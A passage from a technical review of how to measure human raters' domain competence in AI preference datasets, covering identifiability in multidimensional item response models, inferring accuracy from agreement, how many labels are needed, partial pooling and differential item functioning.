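The standard remedy is to fix some loadings at zero. If the medical comparison must have no loading on the second ability, the general–contrast version is no longer allowed. Cui and Xu (2026) work out which patterns of zeros are enough in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*. For K uncorrelated abilities, the minimum is K(K − 1)/2 zeros. Three abilities therefore need three zeros, which could come from one comparison that draws only on medicine and another that draws on medicine and law but not code.

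The positions of the zeros matter as well as their number. One comparison that draws on law and code but not medicine and another that draws only on medicine also give three zeros in total. But each comparison draws on either both law and code or neither, so those two dimensions can still rotate into each other.

Three zero loadings also don't determine the other loadings if each of three comparisons omits a different ability. Cui and Xu give the example of loadings (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The loadings (0, 1.15, 0.82), (0.71, 0, 1.22) and (1.41, 1.73, 0) have zeros in the same places and fit the data equally well once the abilities change to match.

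Real raters' abilities are probably correlated, in which case the minimum is K(K − 1) zeros, with K − 1 for each ability. For three abilities, one purely medical, one purely legal and one purely coding comparison would be enough. The items that don't need medicine fix the medical dimension, because mixing medicine with law or code would give a nonzero medical loading to some item that draws only on law and code, where there must be a zero. Cui and Xu also show that a single dimension can be determined on its own. Two comparisons that draw on law and code in different proportions, and not on medicine, determine the medical loadings up to their scale, even if law and code remain mixed.

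Developers who tag every comparison with exactly one domain impose far more zeros than these minimums, so rotation isn't a problem for them if the tags are right. The theorems take the zeros and the number of abilities as given. If success on the "medical" comparisons depends on checking facts, the zeros still produce a unique answer, but the "medical" label is wrong. Cui and Xu's estimation results are for a complete table, in which everyone answers every item, and require many people and many items.

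Sparse methods assume that most loadings are zero but don't specify in advance which ones. In the table above, they would favor the medicine–law version if most comparisons were purely medical or purely legal, because that version would then have more zeros. They would favor the general–contrast version if most comparisons resembled the one about hospital liability. The dimensions they find therefore depend on the mix of comparisons as well as on the raters.

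*Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2025) tested such a method on simulated answers that depended on four heavily overlapping abilities. With up to ten abilities allowed, the method found four and recovered the pattern of loadings. Chen, Li and Zhang's method found only three.

Li and colleagues give conditions for a unique solution. The loadings must form a staircase, in which each successive ability first affects responses at a later item, and the item difficulties must be identifiable. Their sufficient condition for identifying the difficulties requires at least 2K + 1 items for K abilities, or seven items for three abilities. These results assume that abilities are normally distributed and uncorrelated. When there are more items than people, as is usual in preference data, another theorem sets a loose limit on how far the method can overestimate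 the number of abilities.

### Fitting more abilities than there are

An analyst who doesn't know how many abilities raters have might fit a model with plenty of them and see which ones matter. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (Suzuki, 2026) explains why this causes trouble even after the analyst has dealt with rotation. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes in the parameters alter the probabilities of the answers, can become singular. Some combination of small changes then has no first-order effect on those probabilities.

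Suppose success depends on one ability, but the analyst fits a model with two. The true loadings on the second ability are then all zero. Because the model assumes that abilities are spread symmetrically around zero, raising those loadings slightly has exactly the same effect on the probabilities of the answers as lowering them by the same amount. The probabilities are therefore flat at the true value, so a small change in the loadings barely affects them and is hard to detect from the data.

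Suzuki derives the exact rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the answers respond to small changes. For M items that depend on j abilities, it is

rank = Mj + M − j(j − 1)/2 − κ,

where κ counts any remaining flat directions that come from neither rotation nor excess abilities. With ten items, one true ability and κ = 0, the rank is 20. A model with one ability has 20 parameters, ten loadings and ten difficulties, so the answers respond to all of them. A model with two abilities has 30 parameters and a model with three has 40, but the rank is still 20. Of the ten directions lost with two abilities, one comes from rotation and nine come from the unused ability.

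Analysts often use AIC or BIC, which weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, for choices such as whether to give each rater one ability or one per domain. The standard justification for both requires a nonsingular Fisher information matrix, but testing predictions on held-out answers doesn't. In Chen, Li and Zhang's simulations, this kind of test always chose correctly among two, three and four abilities when the true number was three. When the true number was ten and the options were nine, ten and eleven, it was right in 68% of trials with 1,000 people and 100 items, and in 86% with 2,500 people.

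A parameter may be identifiable even when the matrix is singular, since larger changes to the parameter may still affect the answers. Suzuki leaves that question for later work.

Even with the right number of abilities, the matrix can be singular because a domain has too few items. Suzuki proves that if each item draws on only one ability, each ability needs at least three items. Two items are too few because their four possible patterns of right and wrong answers give only three independent proportions, while the model has four parameters (two loadings and two difficulties). Three items give seven independent proportions for six parameters.

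The proof assumes that abilities are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and that every rater answers every item. Most domains in preference data contain far more than three comparisons. But if each rater judged only one comparison in a domain, even unlimited raters wouldn't help, because the data wouldn't show whether raters who succeed on one comparison also succeed on others in that domain.

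### What agreement alone can recover

All of this takes for granted that somebody can mark the picks right or wrong. Without a key, three raters can be enough to recover accuracy if their errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate whichever response is better. Let p be a rater's accuracy and u = 2p − 1, so that u is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters then agree with probability

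(1 + u₁u₂)/2.

Three raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have u values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%.

We can also work backward from these rates. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32 and u₂u₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If u₁ is 0.8, the others are 0.6 and 0.4, and we have recovered the accuracies. If u₁ is −0.8, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the key is reversed.

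If two raters agree on 74% of two-option comparisons and err independently, their agreement rate determines only that (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 0.48, where p₁ and p₂ are the raters' accuracies. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. More comparisons would measure the agreement rate more precisely but would not show which pair of accuracies is correct.

The calculation uses only pairs of raters, so no comparison needs labels from all three. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) extends this idea to questions with more than two possible answers, assuming that some raters are reasonably well trained.

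Agreement rates can also contradict the model. If each of the three pairs of raters agreed only 45% of the time, each product would be −0.1 and u₁² would also be −0.1, which is impossible. Raters who made independent errors on a single answer key could not produce these rates, even if some did worse than chance, but three raters who each judged by a different standard might.

Hanada and Futami cover the more general case of raters who recognize one answer better than the other. Each rater then has two error rates, and the share of items with each true answer is also unknown. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions, which are enough to determine the unknowns once the sign is fixed, provided that every rater's answers are related to the truth. Two raters are not enough, because they give only three proportions for five unknowns.

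Two raters can be enough, though, if the items fall into two groups with different proportions of true answers and each rater's error rates are the same in both. For example, developers could show a newer model's response first in one group and second in the other. Suppose the newer model's response is better 70% of the time. A rater with 90% accuracy would pick the first response 66% of the time in one group and 34% in the other, a shift of 32 points. A rater with 80% accuracy would shift by 24 points. The ratio of these shifts shows how the raters compare, and the pattern of agreement within each group provides the remaining information needed to estimate their error rates. But the method would fail if the newer model's wins were easier to spot than its losses, because raters' error rates would then differ between the groups.

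Some evidence suggests that the three-rater method can work on real labels. Hanada and Futami used photographs that three people had each sorted into animals and vehicles, with no guarantee that their errors were independent. Error rates estimated from the labels alone were good enough to show which of two adjustments made a classifier's probabilities less accurate. Preference comparisons would be a harder test because they are often much less clear-cut than telling animals from vehicles.

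### Shared difficulty makes raters look better

Raters' errors are not independent when some comparisons are harder than others for everyone. Suppose three equally good raters are each right 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their true accuracy is 75%. They agree with one another 90.5% of the time on easy comparisons and 50.5% on hard ones, for an average of 70.5%. The calculation above then gives u² = 0.41 and an estimated accuracy of 82%.

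The overestimate arises because agreement depends on the product of the raters' u values. Here u is 0.9 on easy comparisons and 0.1 on hard ones, so it averages 0.5, but its square averages 0.41 rather than 0.25 (the square of 0.5). More labels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Data from three raters can't reveal the problem, because three agreement rates are just enough to calculate three accuracies, with nothing left over as a check. A fourth rater makes a check possible. Four raters with a constant accuracy of 82% would be unanimous on 45.4% of comparisons, but with the mix of easy and hard comparisons, they are unanimous on 47.4%.

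Han and colleagues similarly found that, on real data, the Dawid–Skene model, which ignores difficulty, predicted more split votes than occurred for both the sentence pairs and the X-rays.

If the easy half of the comparisons is about law and the hard half about medicine, applying the calculation to each domain separately gives the correct accuracies of 95% and 55%. When raters have opposite specialties, the calculation underestimates their accuracy if the domains are pooled. If one rater is right 95% of the time on law and 55% on medicine, and another is right 55% of the time on law and 95% on medicine, they agree on only 54.5% of all comparisons. Two independent raters with a constant accuracy of 75% would agree on 62.5%. Separating domains helps with both problems, but differences in difficulty within a domain still inflate the estimates.

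### Comparing a rater's abilities across domains

The data don't fix a zero for ability in each domain, which matters most when comparing a rater's ability in one domain with the same rater's ability in another. Suppose a fitted Rasch model gives Vera an ability of 1 in law and 0 in medicine, and gives Will 0 in law and −1 in medicine. Adding 2 to every medical ability and every medical difficulty doesn't change any of the model's probabilities, but Vera now has 1 in law and 2 in medicine. She is still better than Will in both domains, but whether she is better at law than at medicine depends on where the analyst put the zeros.

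Setting each domain's mean to 0 only compares Vera's standing in two pools of raters, which doesn't answer the question. Vera might be far above average in law because few of the raters know any.

If Vera is right on 90% of the legal comparisons and 70% of the medical ones, these accuracy figures don't depend on how the model divides them between ability and difficulty. The data can determine them if there is an answer key, or if the conditions for recovering accuracy from agreement hold in each domain. Developers need these figures to weigh Vera's pick against someone else's. But the figures don't show that Vera knows more law than medicine, since the legal comparisons may have been easier.

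Comparing a rater's abilities in two domains requires a link between the domains. Developers could write gold items with matching errors, such as a dose and a fine that are each ten times too high, but someone would still have to judge whether the two errors are equally hard to spot. A group of raters known to be equally good in both domains could also provide the link, if developers could find such a group.

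In models that multiply a rater's ability, β, by the reward gap between two responses, β = 0 means that the rater is guessing. Fitting such a model can therefore show that someone is guessing about medicine but not about law. But if no comparison connects the two domains, doubling every medical β and halving every medical reward gap leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A rater with a β of 2 in law and 1 in medicine therefore isn't necessarily better at law.

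### Skills and values in the same formula

Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is friendlier. We can describe the difference as x = (1, −1), where the first number is A's lead in accuracy and the second its lead in friendliness. If a rater has the weights w = (2, 0.5), the chance of picking A is

σ(w·x) = σ(2 − 0.5) = 82%.

A rater whose weight w is four times as large for accuracy as for tone may be good at spotting errors and only slightly swayed by tone, or may judge both qualities perfectly well and care four times as much about accuracy. Similarly, a rater with weights (0.5, 2) picks A only 18% of the time, either because they miss the error or because they see it and prefer the friendlier answer. Both interpretations give the same probability for every pick, so no number of picks can decide between them, and calling w an ability is the analyst's choice.

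*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes the problem for human behavior in general. It represents a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many such pairs would fit a person's behavior even if we could predict their every action. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a rater with β = 1 and a reward gap of 2 picks exactly like one with β = −1 and a gap of −2. The first usually picks what they want, while the second wants the opposite and usually fails to pick it. According to the paper, a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right pair.

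When people comparing two responses split evenly between them, they might all be choosing at random, they might form two camps with firm opposite views, or they might all think the responses equally good but have to choose one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again would reveal the two camps, and letting people say they have no preference would reveal the ties.

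Asking raters the same question twice also gives a measure of stable disagreement. If 60% of raters pick A, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If individual raters contradict their own earlier pick 20% of the time, the remaining 28 points reflect stable differences between people. This assumes that raters don't simply remember their first answer, and the researchers tested the method only on simulated data. The method also can't separate taste from competence, since raters who are always fooled by tidy code are consistent too.

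Sign constraints help somewhat in distinguishing abilities from tastes. More skill shouldn't make a rater worse at finding the better response, so an analyst can require abilities to have only positive effects. Tastes can have positive or negative effects, since some people like long answers and others dislike them. If many raters clearly have negative weights on a dimension, it is probably not a skill. This test makes sense only after something else has fixed the rotation, and a misleading cue can also produce negative weights.

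Agreement reliably below 50% is informative for a similar reason. Two raters who guess independently agree half the time, so carelessness or ignorance can't explain a rate of 30%. Opposite tastes could explain it, but so could a deceptive set of comparisons, like the pairs of programs on which the expert agreed with each misled lay rater only 32% of the time.

Gold items can separate ability from taste most directly if the responses differ only in a planted error. A rater who notices a wrong dose then has no reason to choose the response containing it, because the tone and length are the same. Someone who passes these items but picks the friendlier, less accurate answer elsewhere probably has a different taste, though the error there may have been harder to see. A separate question about truthfulness, like the one in MultiPref, would help check whether the rater saw the error.

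## How many labels are needed

Suppose developers write gold items in medicine and give them to two raters, one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 70%. After ten items, the weaker rater will have the higher score about one time in five. More items make this less likely, and a standard calculation gives the approximate number needed.

### Telling two raters apart

Statisticians often want a test that reports a difference between equally good raters only 5% of the time and detects a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. They call this a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the raters' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, each of them must judge about

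n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

gold items. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, the 0.84 sets the power, and the square brackets measure how much luck affects the two scores. For accuracies of 70% and 80%, n = 7.84 × 0.37/0.01 = 290. To compare the same raters equally well in five domains, developers need about 1,450 labels from each.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Gold items per rater in one domain | In five domains |
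|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 30 | 150 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 1,450 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 6,250 |

Halving the difference in accuracy to be detected between two raters roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Thirty gold items can therefore separate a specialist from someone who is nearly guessing, but not a good rater from a fairly good one.

More labels are needed if the answer key comes from other raters, because the key is then sometimes wrong. Suppose the key is right with probability k and its errors are independent of the rater's. A rater with accuracy p then agrees with the key with probability kp + (1 − k)(1 − p). Errors in the key cause some good picks to be scored as wrong and some bad picks as correct, which brings the two raters' scores closer together. The next table assumes the raters who supply the key are each right 75% of the time.

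| Source of the key | Chance that the key is right | Agreement of the 70% and 80% raters | Labels per rater in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 100% | 70% and 80% | 290 |
| Majority of three others | 84% | 64% and 71% | 730 |
| One other rater | 75% | 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

A consensus model can do somewhat better than this simple count of agreements, but it has to use the same labels to work out which raters deserve more weight.

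### Labels per rater in public datasets

MultiPref has 41,844 labels, four for each of its 10,461 comparisons. Huang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and *ResponseRank* all report 227 raters, an average of 184 labels per rater, or 37 per domain if they were split equally among five domains. "Diverging Preferences" reports 189 raters, which would raise the averages to 221 and 44.

If two raters each labeled 37 gold items, a test would detect a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy only 17% of the time. Their accuracies would have to differ by about 27 points for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. MultiPref has no gold items. With the majority label of the other three raters as the answer key, the test would detect the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy only about 10% of the time, not far above its 5% false alarm rate.

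Ties reduce the usable data further, because a model of picks between two responses can't use them. In the version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* used, which leaves out some comparisons because of their length, 26% of labels were ties. Removing ties at that rate would leave 136 of the 184 labels, or 27 per domain. Developers who collect only one label per comparison, as is common, would have about 46 labels per rater from a project of this size, including ties, or nine per domain.

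Many raters also have far fewer labels than average, which is the main reason for the very low reliability scores described earlier. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* split MultiPref by date and kept only the 80 raters with at least 50 labels in the earlier part and 10 in the later part. Some of the excluded raters may have labeled many comparisons but worked in only one of the two periods.

Other preference datasets lack information that the analysis needs. Jha found that PRISM gives each conversation to a single participant, so no two raters judge the same item, and that HelpSteer2 as released doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues worked around the missing identities by using a version of HelpSteer2 with several labels per comparison and treating each position in the list of labels as one rater, so that all the first labels belonged to the same "rater". Reliabilities ranged from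 0.48 to 0.70, and use of the scale also differed between positions. This suggests that the order of the labels isn't random, but a position may still combine the work of many people, so its score can't be used to tell where any one of them is competent.

HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, was filtered to remove much of the disagreement before release. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the developers collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely. If raters could only choose A or B, any five picks would include three that match, so this filter would make every released comparison unanimous. HelpSteer3's raters also indicated how strong their preference was, so some disagreement remains. The filter could still discard the label of the only rater who noticed an error.

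Raters often give few labels outside preference data too. *QuMATL* (2025) reports averages of about 200 labels per rater for CIFAR-10H (a set of labeled photographs), 42 for the image dataset LabelMe, and 46 for a set of music recordings. It also introduces two datasets that average 4,300 and 3,118 labels per rater. Collecting 1,450 labels from one person is therefore feasible, but developers have to plan for it.

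### What the theory guarantees

A model fitted to all raters at once shares information between them, so it might need fewer labels. In *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) consider a table in which each of r people answers each item with a small probability p. They prove that the Rasch model can be estimated if p is at least a constant times ln(r)/r. Below about ln(r)/r, the table probably splits into parts with no people or items in common. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, ln(r)/r is 0.7%, or seven items per person. An earlier result required p to be well above the square root of ln(r)/r, which is 8.3%, or 83 items per person.

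These figures omit the theorem's constant, which is required only to be large enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee precise estimates at the minimum rate, because its bound on the largest squared error is proportional to ln(r)/(rp), which stays the same as the table grows if p falls in proportion to ln(r)/r. The precision of one rater's ability still depends mainly on how many items that rater judged. With 37 items and a 75% success rate, the standard error of the ability is about 0.38. Two raters with accuracies of 70% and 80% on the same 37 items differ in ability by 0.54, which is about the standard error of that difference.

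The proof assumes that whether a person answers an item is random, that each person has one ability, that answers can be marked right or wrong, and that abilities and difficulties stay within a fixed range. It also assumes that the numbers of people and items grow in proportion. MultiPref has 46 times as many comparisons as raters, and its labels fill 1.8% of the possible pairings of raters and comparisons, which is below the 2.4% given by ln(r)/r, where r is the number of raters. This doesn't prove that estimation would fail, because MultiPref guarantees four labels for every comparison instead of leaving the number to chance.

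Having only four labels per comparison causes a different problem. If raters are right 75% of the time, all four will be right on 32% of comparisons. For each of these, the Rasch model fits best with a difficulty of minus infinity, and the comparison contributes nothing to the estimates of ability. Peng and colleagues note that ordinary maximum likelihood stays biased if the number of people or items is fixed, however large the other becomes. Collecting more comparisons with four labels each would therefore not remove the bias, though methods that don't estimate every difficulty separately can avoid it.

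Peng and colleagues mention an educational dataset in which 393,656 people answered an average of 2.6% of 10,000 items. The dataset is nearly as sparse as MultiPref, but each item has about 10,000 answers.

Shejole and colleagues give a condition for BoRaEM, their algorithm for estimating rewards and rater abilities together. With M raters and K responses, the number of picks N should satisfy

N ≥ C × (MK/δ²) × ln(2/η),

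where δ is the error that one step of the proof allows, η is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant. The model has only M + K parameters, one per rater and one per response. With 500 raters and 100 responses, M + K is 600 but MK is 50,000. The condition grows with MK because the proof covers a worst case in which all the information lies in a single pairing of a rater with a response. Random sampling would reach that pairing only about twice in every MK picks.

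The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. BoRaEM ordered 79% of pairs correctly on a dataset of faces for which MK is 37 million, about 150 times the number of picks. The condition also conflicts with another assumption of the proof, that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If raters don't repeat comparisons, each can make at most K − 1 without forming a loop, so N must be below MK. But the constants in the proof put the required N at several times MK or more. Developers therefore can't use the formula to decide how many labels to collect.

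For models with several abilities, the theorem of Li and colleagues on overestimating the number of abilities requires, among other conditions,

√(S × k × (ln J)² / n)

to approach zero as the data grow, where n is the number of people, J the number of items, k the number of abilities and S the number of items that draw on each ability. With MultiPref's 227 raters and 10,461 comparisons in five equal domains, the expression is about 63.

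### What simulations add

Shejole and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 raters, 100 items and between 2,000 and 100,000 picks (4 to 200 per rater). In one version, abilities ranged evenly from −1 to 1, so half the raters tended to pick the worse item. Models that include rater ability did much better than plain Bradley–Terry at every sample size. This is unsurprising, since the two halves' picks largely cancel out when a model treats all raters alike.

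In the other version, abilities ranged from 0 to 1, so no rater was adversarial. With few picks per rater, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM, HBTL or Crowd-BT, all of which estimate abilities. Those three models have 500 more parameters, and with so little data, errors in estimating them reduced accuracy more than modeling ability improved it. They beat Bradley–Terry only once there were enough picks. Preference data probably resemble this version more closely, because most raters are trying to pick the better response. Separate abilities for five domains would mean estimating 2,500 abilities instead of 500, so the models would probably need even more picks to beat Bradley–Terry.

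Simulations of models with several abilities have mostly used response tables with far fewer missing answers. When Li and colleagues' method recovered four overlapping abilities, every simulated person had answered every item. Even with complete data, an established algorithm given the correct number of abilities failed to find the pattern of loadings. Li and colleagues' success therefore doesn't show that 37 labels per domain are enough, especially without an answer key.

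### Pulling estimates toward the average

One way to need fewer labels is partial pooling, which combines a rater's own result with the average for all raters:

estimate = ω × own result + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of true ability across raters, and V is the variance that chance adds to one rater's result. Suppose accuracy in medicine averages 70% across raters, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 0.01. On ten gold items, V is about 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021 and ω is 0.32. A rater who scores 90% then has an estimated accuracy of 76%.

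| Gold items | Weight ω | Estimate after a score of 90% | Typical error of raw scores | Typical error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 76% | 14 points | 8 points |
| 37 | 0.64 | 83% | 8 points | 6 points |
| 290 | 0.93 | 89% | 3 points | 3 points |

Pooling reduces the average error but underestimates rare specialists. After ten items, someone whose true accuracy is 95% would get a pooled estimate of 78% on average, which is 17 points too low, while their raw score would typically be off by only 7 points. Pooling also doesn't help identify specialists when everyone has judged the same number of items, because it moves all scores toward the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

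Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to people who score AI responses from 0 to 100. The method takes the reward r that a shared reward model gives a response and predicts a rater's score as

score = αr + β.

The offset β is high for a lenient rater and low for a severe one, and the slope α shows how far the rater spreads scores apart. PEBS works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate line to each rater's scores.
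2. Estimate how much the true slopes vary, by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the fitted slopes. Do the same for the offsets.
3. Pull each rater's slope and offset toward the average, using the formula for ω.

In an invented example, raters' slopes average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and a slope fitted to n ratings has a sampling variance of 400/n. A rater with a fitted slope of 4 gets a pooled slope of 9.3 after 6 ratings and 5.4 after 144. Among the 1,394 PRISM raters whom Raj analyzed, 6 and 144 were the smallest and largest numbers of ratings.

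On held-out PRISM scores, a single line for all raters had a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. Pooling matters more when ratings are scarce. PEBS beat the single line once each rater had 5 ratings, while separate lines without pooling needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings per rater, PEBS did worse than the single line.

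These results concern raters' severity and use of the scale more than their competence. Pooling the offsets alone gave a 7.5% improvement, most of the total, and such an improvement appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about quality. A rater's line also can't change which of two responses gets the higher predicted score, as long as its slope is positive. PEBS left the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged at 68.3%.

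PEBS reduced the error on MultiPref by only 0.5%. A formula had predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of scores, but it predicted 18% for MultiPref, probably because it assumes normally distributed scores and MultiPref's labels are ordered categories. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that pooling most affects people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

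### Predicting ability and difficulty from features

Pooling works better if it pulls a rater's estimated abilities toward those of similar people instead of toward the average for everybody. *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT* (Nydick, Liao and Lockwood, 2026) describes a model of this kind, which the language-learning company Duolingo developed for large banks of automatically generated questions. Each test taker sees only a tiny part of the bank, so many questions have few answers. SPICE predicts each person's abilities from known features of the person and each question's parameters from features of the question, then adjusts both predictions to fit the answers. It allows several abilities per person.

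Rater features could include a medical degree, years of programming experience or native language. Comparison features could include the subject, the length of the responses and the type of error a developer planted. If similar comparisons have similar difficulties, labels on one help estimate the difficulty of the others, which would ease the problem of having only four labels per comparison.

The number of labels saved depends on how well the features predict ability. Suppose raters with medical degrees average 85% in medicine and everyone else 65%, with a standard deviation of 6 points within each group. A new rater with a degree would start with an estimate of 85% before labeling anything. But a self-taught specialist who is right 95% of the time would be estimated at only 69% on average after ten gold items, compared with 78% under ordinary pooling. Because raters without degrees rarely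 do so well, it takes more evidence to raise the estimate far above their group's average.

In Raj's results, age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English hardly explained how PRISM raters used the scale. The only clear relationship was between gender and the offset, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Professional training may predict competence in a subject better than these features predict severity, but developers would have to check that with gold items.

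SPICE also doesn't remove the need for an answer key or for linkage between raters and items. Nydick and colleagues describe the model and its software but don't compare the model's accuracy with that of simpler methods, so it's unclear how many labels the features would save.

### How many gold items to include

Gold items give the best information about a rater, but they use up labels that could have gone to new comparisons. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best number of gold items when people estimate quantities such as prices. If each rater answers ℓ items and the analyst uses only the gold items to correct for each rater's tendency to guess too high or too low, the best number is about √ℓ. If the analyst estimates the raters' tendencies and the unknown answers together, it falls to about ℓ/√m, where m is the number of items without known answers.

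For a rater with 184 labels, the square-root rule gives about 13 gold items. The joint rule would give about two in a dataset of MultiPref's size, although its proof assumes equal numbers of raters and items. Both numbers are far below 290 because Liu, Steyvers and Ihler want accurate answers to the items, and errors in judging individual raters partly cancel when several raters answer each one. With 13 gold items, the standard error of one rater's accuracy is about 12 percentage points, which is too large to decide whether that person is competent in medicine.

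A short test can be useful if raters differ widely. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 raters whose true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and each rater answered 10 gold items. An algorithm that allowed for the noise in their scores chose fewer than ten raters. Their combined answers were better than those of the group formed by spending the whole budget on the highest scorers. More gold items improved the algorithm's choice further.

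If all raters get the same gold items, developers have to write each item only once, and no rater gets an easier test than another. If raters also tend to fail on the same hard items, comparing them directly takes fewer than 290 items. The main drawback is the time it takes raters. If all 227 MultiPref raters judged 1,450 gold items, they would produce about 329,000 labels, nearly eight times as many as the whole dataset contains. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also notes that when a small pool of gold items repeats, raters can recognize and flag them.

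### Choosing items for each rater

Computerized tests save time by choosing each question according to the person's earlier answers. A question that is much too easy or much too hard reveals little. For a comparison with a guessing floor of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, let s = σ(θ − b), so that the chance of a correct pick is (1 + s)/2. The information that the pick gives about ability is then

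s²(1 − s)/(1 + s).

A comparison gives the most information about a rater's ability when s is 0.62, which means the rater has an 81% chance of being right. One such comparison gives about as much information as two comparisons on which the rater is right 95% of the time, or eleven on which the rater is right 55% of the time. The best comparison gives about a third as much information as the best open-ended question in the Rasch model, because a correct pick may be a lucky guess.

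To choose items this way, developers must already know each item's difficulty, which takes many earlier labels or good predictions from features. They also need a large pool, or the most informative items will be used repeatedly. Because the choices depend on earlier answers, the data no longer meet the random assignment assumption in Peng and colleagues' theorem. Nydick and colleagues note that when a test adapts to several abilities, all the answers generally have to be analyzed together to avoid distorted estimates.

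Sending real work to the rater who currently looks best is meant to get good labels, which is a different goal from measuring ability. Someone who does badly on the first few medical comparisons by chance may never receive another, so their low estimate would never be corrected. Developers can prevent this by assigning some comparisons at random, though some of these will go to weaker raters.

### Planning the overlap

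Developers can also get more accurate estimates from the same number of labels by planning which people judge which items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that when analysts estimate raters and answers together, the error depends on how well shared items connect the raters. Random assignment with equal workloads connects them well even if each person judges only a small share of the items. If teams work almost entirely on separate batches, the same number of labels gives worse estimates.

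The number of labels needed also depends on how many raters label each comparison. MultiPref could have collected its 41,844 labels on 3,487 comparisons, with 12 labels each instead of four. If every rater is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 11 other raters is right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for three others. Telling a 70% rater from an 80% rater would then take about 350 labels in a domain instead of 730. But the reward model would have only a third as many comparisons to learn from.

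Developers could also limit each rater to two of the five domains. With 184 labels, each rater would then have 92 per domain instead of 37, and with gold items the smallest difference that a test could detect with 80% power would fall from about 27 points to 18. If developers spread the raters evenly over the ten possible pairs of domains, about 23 people would work in each pair, enough for a rough estimate of the correlation between abilities in the two domains. But if the true correlation were 0.6, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.14 even if the raters' abilities were known exactly. Predictions of how a rater would do in the other three domains would therefore remain uncertain.

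## Differential item functioning and its relation to ability

Most raters supply too few labels to estimate their ability in each domain precisely, but developers can pool the labels of similar raters and compare groups. For example, nurses and programmers might do equally well over a whole set of comparisons, yet nurses might be right far more often on one comparison about a drug interaction. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). Testing companies routinely look for it to find questions that may be unfair to some group of test takers. The same methods might show which groups of raters are competent on which subjects.

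### What counts as DIF

An item has DIF if people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For the nurses and programmers, this means that

P(correct | θ, nurse) ≠ P(correct | θ, programmer)

for at least some values of θ, the ability that the whole set of comparisons measures.

The groups can get different results on a comparison that has no DIF. Suppose that on some comparison, raters of low ability are right 60% of the time and raters of high ability 90%, whatever their profession. If 80% of the nurses but only 20% of the programmers have high ability, the nurses will be right 84% of the time and the programmers 66%. The whole gap comes from a difference in ability, which psychometricians call impact. Two groups can also do equally well on a comparison that has DIF, if the group at a disadvantage on it is more able overall.

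Frederic Lord wrote in 1980 that an item is clearly biased if its response function differs between groups (quoted in NCME's *Differential Item Functioning Slides*, 2025). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, more cautiously treat DIF as a reason to inspect an item. Their view fits the drug comparison better, because nurses may simply know more about drugs.

DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. Let the nurses' advantage over programmers of the same ability, measured in log-odds, be

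δ + γθ.

If γ is 0, the advantage is the same at every level of ability and the DIF is uniform. Otherwise the advantage changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform. In the table, the uniform advantage is 1 and the non-uniform advantage is 1 − 0.5θ.

| Ability θ | Programmers | Nurses, uniform DIF | Nurses, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 88% |

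Non-uniform DIF like this could arise if the most able programmers look up the interaction and so match the nurses' accuracy. Under uniform DIF, the gap in log-odds is constant, but the gap in accuracy still varies with ability, from 23 percentage points at θ = 0 to 7 at θ = 2.

### Testing one comparison by hand

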